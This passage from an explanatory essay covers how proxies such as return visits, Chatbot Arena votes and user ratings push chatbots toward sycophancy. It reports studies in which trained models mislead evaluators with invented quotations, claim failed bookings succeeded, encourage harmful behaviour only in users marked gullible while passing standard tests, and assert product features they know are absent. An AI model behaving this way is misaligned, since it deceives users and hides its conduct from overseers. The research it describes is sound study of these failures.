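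Return visits reflect only the errors that users discover. Suppose that 60% of users return the next day if they have not discovered an error, but only 20% if they have. A new version is warmer, which adds 1 percentage point to the return rate, but it gives wrong answers 10 percentage points more often. For code, users might discover nine errors in ten. The extra errors then lower the return rate by 0.10 × 0.9 × 40 = 3.6 points, for a net fall of 2.6. For questions about history or a mild symptom, users might discover one error in ten. The extra errors then lower the return rate by only 0.4 points, so it rises by 0.6 even though the answers are worse. Return visits are therefore a reasonable guide to usefulness when users discover most errors, but a poor one when they mostly take the chatbot's word.

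HH is the obvious counterexample, if the four employees are right that users were more likely to return to it daily. One could reply that the test was too short, and that flattery drives people away over several months, much as exaggerated headlines did on Facebook. But daily use rose when OpenAI trained on side-by-side choices, which apparently impressed its staff, while science and reasoning scores hardly moved. Some of that increase may reflect real usefulness, since people also want clear emails and a pleasant manner, which science and reasoning tests do not measure.

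OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed over 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Frequent use is therefore not a reliable sign that a user is doing well, although it may not be the cause of these outcomes, since lonely or troubled people may use ChatGPT more.

Makers of companion chatbots were openly optimising for engagement before the April 2025 update. Chai Research, which runs an app for conversations with chatbot characters, described its method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). Its engineers trained a reward model on labels taken automatically from users' behaviour, and used it to pick the highest-scoring of several candidate replies. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users,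 conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. This may have reduced accuracy only slightly, because small talk contains few factual claims. Applied to medical questions, the same reward would favour answers that kept the patient talking, whether or not they were accurate.

Meta's researchers have since studied a general assistant that uses tools. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a user would start another session within six hours. They wanted to forecast the engagement results of seven-day A/B tests before any user had seen the new version. In the latest batch of 113 comparisons, the classifier alone made 72 definite predictions, of which 24 were correct and 31 were in the wrong direction. All 31 involved two versions from different capability tiers. When the researchers combined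 the classifier with other information, chiefly the tier, 58 of 75 definite predictions were correct and none were in the wrong direction.

So predicting whether a user will return within hours can be a poor guide even to engagement over the following week, which is itself a proxy. Meta uses the combined score to choose which training checkpoints and standing instructions to A/B test, with people reviewing the choices, but does not train its assistant on the score. This is weaker optimisation than using the score as a reward, but it is still selection on a proxy. It is much like picking the best of 16 answers, except that each candidate is a whole version of the assistant.

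Li and colleagues state that their target "is not user welfare" and warn that tuning toward it can reward needlessly long interaction. They also disagree, in effect, with OpenAI's interpretation of a return visit. A user who comes back an hour later because the first answer failed gets the same label as one who comes back because it worked.

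## Chatbot Arena: human votes as a measure of quality

OpenAI does not publish its thumbs ratings or return rates, but anyone can see how its models rank on LM Arena, the voting site that Altman cited to staff in his December memo. The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie.

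### From votes to a ranking

If the site simply counted wins, a model could climb by meeting weak opponents. It uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, the same method that turns raters' choices into a reward model's scores. Software gives every model a score and adjusts the scores until the differences between them best predict the votes. The scale is the one used for chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If model A leads model B by D points, then

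P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of its contests with B. A lead of 17 points gives only 52%. Many models have similar scores, so a difference that few visitors would notice can move a model several places. Arena now shows each model's rank with the best and worst places that the margins of error allow.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes Chatbot Arena as the standard way for the press, industry and academic researchers to compare chatbots. Its visitors bring new questions every day, and these include the open-ended requests people make of chatbots, which multiple-choice tests do not resemble. Developers usually end up with several candidate versions of a model, each good at different things, and a clear lead on the leaderboard can decide which one they release.

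Developers also gain data from taking part. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the site's data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result does not show how people would have voted.

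### Two versions of Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models in early April 2025. In the launch announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Meta said that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on LM Arena. That put it in second place. The downloadable Maverick was a different version, which came 32nd when LM Arena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

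LM Arena published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version, whose answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. LM Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven results elsewhere on early problems with the software that ran the models.

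The fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in votes because the scores were so close together. It also does not show that the experimental version was less accurate than the released one. The released Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models at launch on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines the results of many tests. The two lists cover different models, but Meta evidently had a better result to advertise from the votes than from tests of ability.

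### Adjusting for style

The site already had a way to estimate how much of a model's score came from presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry calculation. With length alone, it becomes

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

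where γ is the estimated pull of length on voters. Dividing by the total length means that 20 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) matter when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but hardly at all when they have 500 and 520. The full version also counts headings, lists and bold type. Length turned out to matter far more than the other three. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

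The same adjustment moved the experimental Maverick only from second to fifth, so length and formatting cannot account for most of its advantage over the released version. Tone may account for some of the rest. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a language model to label the tone of answers on the site. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a lead of almost 100 points. Once the analysis also accounted for which models wrote the answers and how long they were, a very positive tone had about an eighth of the effect of length, and emojis made almost no difference. The experimental Maverick dropped again when the site adjusted for tone as well as style.

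All these adjustments rely on observational data. A long answer may be long because it sets out its reasoning, and adjusting for length then penalises something useful, as Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge. The adjustment also affects only the published ranking, so a developer who trains on the raw votes still trains on voters' taste for length.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

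Singh and colleagues examined two million contests involving 243 models and found that some developers tested many versions under false names and published the score of only one. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 release, and Google had ten between January and March. The researchers found no such variants from academic laboratories. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the site and had complained to the site's organisers that its models seldom appeared.

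Choosing the best of many versions raises a score in two ways. The first is luck, because every score is based on a limited number of votes. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, so the 17-point gap was consistent with chance. With 27 identical variants and similar margins, the highest score would be about 21 points too high on average, which would raise the predicted win rate against an equally good model from 50% to 53%.

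The second is that voters really do prefer some versions to others. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between, although luck could explain part of that gap too.

Arena's reply dealt mainly with gains from luck. It calculated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would shrink to nothing as new votes arrived. Singh and colleagues had reported much larger gains from simulations, about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another, but Arena pointed out that the size of these gains depended on a spread they had chosen. It added that any developer could test several versions and that it had published its policy in March 2024. Arena has the stronger argument about luck, since new votes do remove its effect.

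Fresh votes do not remove the second kind of gain, and Arena does not think they should, because it wants to help developers find their best models. But "best" here means the version voters prefer. Picking one of 27 models by votes can lower accuracy in the same way as picking the best of 16 answers in the first section. Willison complained that Arena's first response had skipped the issue he found most interesting, that unpublished scores encourage developers to game the ranking and hide how well they are really doing.

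### The site in 2026

Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several unreleased versions of a model and see the results privately. If a developer releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A model that appears on the leaderboard before its public release must be identical to the released version, or Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can be retested. The experimental Maverick would have broken this rule. The April version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also said that developers could choose a public model's standing instructions, but the current rules omit that sentence.

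Since March 2026, Arena has also collected votes by turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into side-by-side comparisons partway through. It began counting these votes in May. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now corrects for both biases.

Arena's *Product Changelog* records two additions in July 2026. The first ranks models by the factual accuracy of their answers as well as by preference, which addresses the main weakness of votes as evidence. The second, introduced two weeks later, ranks models automatically using reward models built on millions of users' votes. This avoids waiting for people to vote, but a developer who tuned a chatbot against such a score would be repeating the experiment in which Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation.

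### Whether voters reward flattery

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that sycophancy was common in five AI assistants. The assistants often gave up a correct answer when the user merely asked "Are you sure?" They also changed their feedback to suit the user's preferences and repeated the user's mistakes. A popular explanation is that people prefer answers that agree with them, and that training on their choices teaches chatbots to agree.

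*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested that explanation on three collections of human choices. In the first, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. The second consisted of Chatbot Arena votes. In the third, Community Alignment, which was built to study differences in values, people in five countries chose among four answers.

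The researchers took 41,783 items in which the user made a claim. A language model graded each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it, and separately judged whether the claim was valid. On a sample of 299 answers, its judgements of inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

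| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

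Much of the preference for agreement is harmless. When a user is right about a fact, the better answer usually agrees with them, and a voter who picks it is not asking for flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the popular explanation is too simple.

However, Chatbot Arena fits it better than the other two. Its widest gap in the table is for moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, such as a user's unjustified account of who was to blame in a quarrel. The gap also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, whereas in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. One likely reason is that Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so they are the users an agreeable answer sides with. But the three collections also contain different conversations, and two answers on the Arena usually come from different models.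 If the more agreeable model also wrote better, part of the gap is due to better writing rather than agreement.

When two Arena answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this overall preference weak, and it is weak for a single voter, but training can amplify it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 59% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.36. The first section's formula for ideal training multiplies each answer's old probability by e raised to the power β × reward, so a larger β gives the reward more influence. If a chatbot agrees 20% of the time and nothing else affects the reward, training would raise that to 26% with β at 1 and to 90% with β at 10. Real rewards also depend on much else, such as correctness, which can counteract this effect. The Meta researchers did not train a model on the votes, so their results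 cannot show how much training would amplify the preference in practice.

### Graders that reward agreement

Companies also train chatbots on the judgements of other language models, which follow a written set of grading criteria, or rubric. From 3,602 values, Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 that were well-meaning but might make such a grader favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They had Claude Opus write the rubrics without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric still included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

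For each value, they then trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, one to express the value and the other to express its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to express the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The difference, 2.95 percentage points before rounding, had grown from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500, so it might have kept growing. For supportiveness alone, the difference was 5.98 points.

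These effects are modest, and the values were selected to produce them. A neutral rubric gave 37.9%, two points below the emphasised average. Of twenty values picked at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it. The experiment shows that a company can accidentally teach some sycophancy through a rubric's wording, without any human votes, but not how often companies do so.

### Profiles, memory and chat histories

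A chatbot can also become more sycophantic after training, when it is given information about the user, as OpenAI had sometimes seen with ChatGPT's memory. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on about 3,300 messages, each written as if by a particular fictional user to draw the model's agreement. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

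In the control conditions, another user's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about maths, science and coding slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, so extra text did not cause the rise. When that conversation came between the user's own profile and the message, the total increase fell to 2.42 points, so a profile seems to matter most when it comes just before the message. But long personal conversations also raised agreement by about two points, even when they came from a different user, so part of the effect may come from a sociable setting rather than facts about the person.

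*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real chat histories. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini everyday questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged that the person behaved badly in all ten. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it contained no hint that the user had done something wrong.

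| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with a memory profile (points) | Change with the full chat history (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change | +25 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 |

For three of the models, a short summary of the user had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The summary came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction had more effect than the facts about the user. Llama 4 Scout also became 15 points more sycophantic after conversations that had nothing to do with the user. The researchers built their own memory profiles because they could not test the commercial versions, so the figures may not apply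 to ChatGPT or Gemini as people use them.

In a second task, which matters more for collective inquiry, two of the models explained policies on ten political subjects, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. The chat history made no difference on average. But when a model had correctly inferred a student's politics, its explanations moved closer to the student's views, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Two people with opposite politics could therefore get different answers to the same question, even if neither stated their politics in it.

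### Why measures of sycophancy disagree

The 45-point rise for Gemini and the 7-point average in the Meta study are hard to compare, because one test counts missing criticism in personal advice and the other counts failures to challenge a doubtful claim. This problem affects the whole field. In their review of 70 papers, Ye and colleagues found that Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model in SycEval, which tests whether models give way when a user disputes a fact, but as the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which tests how models protect a user's self-image when giving advice. Differences between versions of Gemini might contribute to this gap, but a model can give way on facts and still be blunt about a user's behaviour.

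The ranking of models by sycophancy can change even within one test. In Jain and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sycophantic of the five models when given no context. With the estimated effect of a memory profile added, its sycophancy rises to about 75%, second only to GPT 4.1 Mini.

Researchers have also studied some forms far more than others. Of the 70 papers, 44 covered models that openly abandon a correct answer, and only one covered models that quietly lower their standards to protect a user's sense of competence. The first is easier to measure because researchers can compare the model's response with a right answer. For advice, they need another benchmark, and Jain and colleagues used the verdicts of Reddit users, which are also a kind of vote.

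Ye and colleagues describe a standard, proposed by Katherine Atwell and colleagues, for judging sycophancy without knowing the right answer. A user's opinion is some evidence, so a model may reasonably move towards it. Sycophancy is any movement beyond what that evidence justifies. Suppose a model gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, and users assert such claims twice as often when they are true as when they are false. The user's assertion should raise the model's estimate to 46%, and a model that jumped to 70% would be sycophantic even if the claim proved correct. This standard is hard to apply because it requires knowing how reliable users are on each subject.

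Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts. Although 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, they disagreed about which behaviours count. Most recognised open flattery, but they were divided over softened criticism and a reassuring tone. A company's promise to fix sycophancy can therefore mean different things. OpenAI reported that it had reduced sycophancy in GPT-5, yet on ELEPHANT the model still often validated users when giving personal advice. Other researchers have found that agreement and praise are separable inside a model, and that they can reduce one without the other, so a company could stop its chatbot from giving in on facts without making it less complimentary.

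## Training experiments in which approval rises and accuracy falls

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured voters' preference for agreement but did not train a chatbot on the votes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues had already trained a chatbot on human feedback in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024; ICLR 2025). They used tasks with known right answers, so they could count how often the model was right and how often people believed it.

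### Wrong answers that pass inspection

The first task used passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage and argue for its choice. Wen and colleagues applied RLHF to it twice, with different reward models. One was trained on 38,716 Chatbot Arena votes, and the other on people's judgements of arguments about similar passages.

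For a programming task, they trained another small model, Deepseek-Coder-7B. Each problem came with 34 tests on average, and they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

People then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing which answers came from the model after RLHF. For the reading task, 35 freelancers could see the passage but had three minutes per answer, too little time to read it all carefully. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

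| | Reading, Arena votes | Reading, judgements of arguments | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed. With the Arena votes, Wen and colleagues measured a fall of 1.8 points to about 50%, the level expected from guessing between two answers. With the other reading reward, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

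The evaluators were no less careful after RLHF, spending slightly longer on programs and running slightly more tests. But the model trained with RLHF invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and its programs were harder to read. One of its programs passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test the evaluator wrote.

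As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for correct answers. These models became more accurate, and evaluators' approval of their wrong answers rose much less. The extra persuasiveness therefore came from the original reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### What the reward model could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found two serious problems in the code for the reading task. The training software cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage. Because the chatbot usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, there was little to reward except a persuasive argument.

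Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Arena-votes experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the whole passage to both the chatbot and the reward model, and had the chatbot reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose.

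Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two set-ups, although they found that the code for the programming set-up cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen, the original paper's first author, told them that the reward model lacked the passage because human judges in earlier research had lacked it. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations. Wen's team also argued that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories often have to shorten long texts.

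The criticism greatly weakens the paper as evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which developers try to give the model and the reward enough information. The original result still applies when they fail, and raters often lack the evidence. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about a medieval treaty rarely has the treaty to hand. Chandna and colleagues accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Carroll had helped to lead one of the main studies supporting it.

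### Targeting 2% of users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Each round of training made the best-rated conversations more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely. The updated model then generated new conversations, and training continued until ratings stopped rising.

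In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a flight or a restaurant table, and the booking tool failed. Only the chatbot could see the error message. Users tended to give bad ratings when they were told about the failure, and the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as returning to a drug they had given up, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.

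Few real people would reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only 2% of users did. Each conversation included a memory text describing the user's character. The trained chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in users whose text made them sound gullible and gave everyone else ordinary advice. One simulated chef confessed to shouting at his staff and his wife. The chatbot praised him for facing the problem when the memory text described him as independent, but when the text described him as gullible, the chatbot told him that his staff were incompetent and his wife should be more submissive.

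Describing someone as gullible gives the chatbot an unusually clear cue. In follow-up experiments where half the users rewarded harm, the chatbot could also tell users apart by subtler differences in their first messages, though in some cases slightly less well.

Standard tests did not detect the change. The chatbot trained with 2% of such users scored 0.13 on a test of sycophantic answers, compared with 0.14 before training, and its toxicity score fell from 0.12 to 0.10. These tests contained no memory text that might set off the behaviour. Even in a test with realistic users, the change would be hard to detect from an average score, because completely changing how the chatbot treats 2% of users can move the average by at most two percentage points.

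Two attempted remedies had mixed results. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training, in some runs as three-quarters of the total. The chatbot remained harmful in conversations about personal problems, but its sycophancy score fell to 0.06, which made it look safer than the original model. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. When a user worried that subtitles might be tiring, it agreed and suggested trying a trailer first.

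The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harm, so the experiment cannot show how many real users would do so. It does suggest that ratings from users are riskier than ratings from paid raters, about whom a chatbot usually has no information. A user profile can make a chatbot more agreeable even without training on that user's ratings. If developers do train on them, the profile can also help the model predict which falsehoods the user will reward.

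### A shop assistant that stops reporting what it knows

The model lacked most of the passage in the reading task and a working tool in the booking task. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead studied a chatbot that had the facts. They trained small Llama models as assistants in a simulated shop. For each request, the assistant could see a table of three products' features, but the customer could not. The customer, played by the larger Llama-3.1-70B, asked about a feature it wanted, decided whether to buy, and chose which of two assistants had served it better. Training used 10,000 of these comparisons.

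The researchers also calculated how much the customer really gained. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. During training, satisfaction rose steadily while the average real gain fell below zero, meaning that customers would have done better on average to buy nothing.

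In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues tested these trained assistants in 3,600 scenarios. They varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product and recorded how often it claimed that the product had the feature the customer wanted.

| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature was there, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
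| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The share of answers that matched the table fell from 71% to 44%, averaged over the three conditions. After training, over 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, which Liang and colleagues report as a 48% increase.

The paper's title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it, whereas a bullshitter does not care either way. To measure this indifference in a model, Liang and colleagues asked it a separate multiple-choice question about the same feature and treated the probability it gave to "true" as its belief. They then calculated

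Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims to the customer. The index is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs perfectly or reverse them perfectly, as a consistent liar's would. It is 1 if they are unrelated. RLHF raised it by 0.285.

The model's beliefs changed much less than its claims. It could often still identify the right answer in multiple-choice questions after it had stopped giving that answer to customers, so teaching it more about the products would not have solved the problem. The index is a rough measure, because a model that answers yes to almost everything will score close to 1 whatever the reason, and a multiple-choice answer may not capture everything the model has learned about a product.

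Training also increased paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns but not its risks. Checking each sentence separately for false claims would not catch this. Paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 on the customer's gain score before RLHF and 0.89 afterwards.

The effects were smaller outside the shop. When Liang and colleagues tested the models on 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant, paltering and three other forms of misleading talk rose by 8% to 10%, compared with 27% to 58% in the shop. A language model did the labelling for these counts, and people given the same task agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would by chance.

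### When a false answer pays

The same calculation can explain the results for the shop, the bookings and the reading passages. Suppose an honest but disappointing answer earns a reward of a. A false but pleasing answer earns b if the rater believes it and nothing if the rater catches it, which happens with probability c. On average, the false answer earns more when

(1 − c) × b > a

or, rearranged, when c is below 1 − a/b. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.9, falsehood pays whenever raters catch fewer than 44% of false answers. In terms of the best-of-16 example, accuracy and appeal become negatively correlated when the truth is disappointing, and poor checking leaves the weight on appeal too high.

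The booking customers could not see the error message, so c was close to zero. In the reading experiment, the reward model had no passage to check, and Chandna and colleagues raised c by supplying it. Liang and colleagues raised c in the shop by letting the simulated customer find out how the purchase had turned out before giving a rating. They call this method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. With it, satisfaction and real gain rose together, and the gain became positive.

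Training can also lower c. In the Arena-votes experiment, evaluators withheld approval from 53% of wrong answers before RLHF but only 30% afterwards. If a and b are still 0.5 and 0.9, a false answer's average score rises from 0.42 to 0.63, while an honest answer scores 0.5. So if developers had used those evaluators' ratings for another round of training, false answers would have scored higher than honest ones, because the first round had made wrong answers harder to spot.

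Feedback given in hindsight, like return visits, reflects only the errors that people discover. A customer soon finds out if a television has the wrong resolution, but a voter may never learn whether a chatbot was right about the effects of a tax.

### Persuading an audience

The largest body of evidence from real people is about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made.

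Additional training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to persuade made them up to 27% more so. Both had a larger effect than personalisation or using a larger model. The methods worked by getting the models to use more information in their arguments, and where they increased persuasion they also systematically reduced accuracy.

This does not establish that the false claims themselves persuaded people. A model pushed to produce many facts may run out of true ones, and listeners may respond to the quantity. In that case, developers could penalise false claims without making the model much less persuasive. But a reward based only on how far people change their minds does not discourage false claims once the true ones run out, because people cannot check every claim during a conversation.

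A human opponent can challenge false claims in a debate, but may now be outmatched by AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this competition by optimising language models that acted as sellers, election candidates and social media users to win over audiences.

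| Simulated setting | Competitive gain | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%; promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

The models changed in these ways even when their instructions told them to stay truthful. The social media figure looks large partly because it is a relative increase, and a rise from 2% of posts to just under 6% would produce it. The gains are small by comparison, but a seller in a competitive market or a candidate in a close election may feel unable to give up 5%. European parties told Facebook they felt a similar pressure to attack their opponents. El and Zou show that, at least in simulation, the objective alone can cause such a change without anyone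 deciding to deceive.

### Warmth without a reward

Accuracy can also fall when nobody is optimising for approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote chatbot answers from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained five models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers.

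Before this training, the models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Afterwards, error rates were an average of 7.4 percentage points higher. The increase was largest for medicine, at 8.6 points, and smallest for general knowledge, at 4.9. The increase also depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors after warmth training (points) |
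|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the chatbot | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The range of 10 to 30 points in the paper's summary is higher than most of these averages and presumably describes particular models and conditions.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. All but the smallest of the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only to 7.0 points. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same answers, accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved. Telling a model to be warm, without any training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

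Their explanation is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting one another. A model that learns from human writing will pick up both habits, and training that strengthens one may strengthen the other. If so, better checking by raters would not fully solve the problem. Arena's voters prefer very positive answers, so training on their votes could increase warmth and, with it, some errors, even if every voter marked down the false answers they saw.

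This matters for OpenAI, which has used feedback about GPT-4o's warmth to shape later models. The experiment does not show that warmth and accuracy are incompatible. The rewritten answers sounded warm, but the researchers did not select them to show a friendly speaker telling someone they are wrong. Training on many examples of friendly correction might produce a chatbot that is both kind and accurate.

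### Older models and stronger pressure

The teams of Wen, Williams, Liang and Ibrahim trained only models from 2023 or 2024, most of which had just 7 or 8 billion parameters. The two papers from 2026 do not provide results for newer models, since Chandna and colleagues also used a Llama model from 2024. Ibrahim and colleagues found the effect in both large and small models, which gives some reason to expect it in newer systems, but developers have since changed how they train models.

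Making models more capable could reduce the problem or make it worse. A model that can find the right answer can win approval without bluffing, which may be why accuracy no longer fell when Chandna and colleagues gave their newer model the shortened passages. But people also ask more capable models harder questions, whose answers are harder to check. And the shop assistants gave false answers even though they had the correct ones in front of them.

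The experiments also applied more one-sided pressure than a company normally would. Williams and colleagues had no separate reward for accuracy, and the shop assistants learned only from which service the customer preferred. OpenAI's rewards for ChatGPT include one for correctness. In the calculation above, this raises a and lowers b, so false answers are rewarded less often. But developers can apply it only to questions whose answers they or their software can check, and users ask many other questions.

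## Test scores that reward guessing, and answers a machine can check

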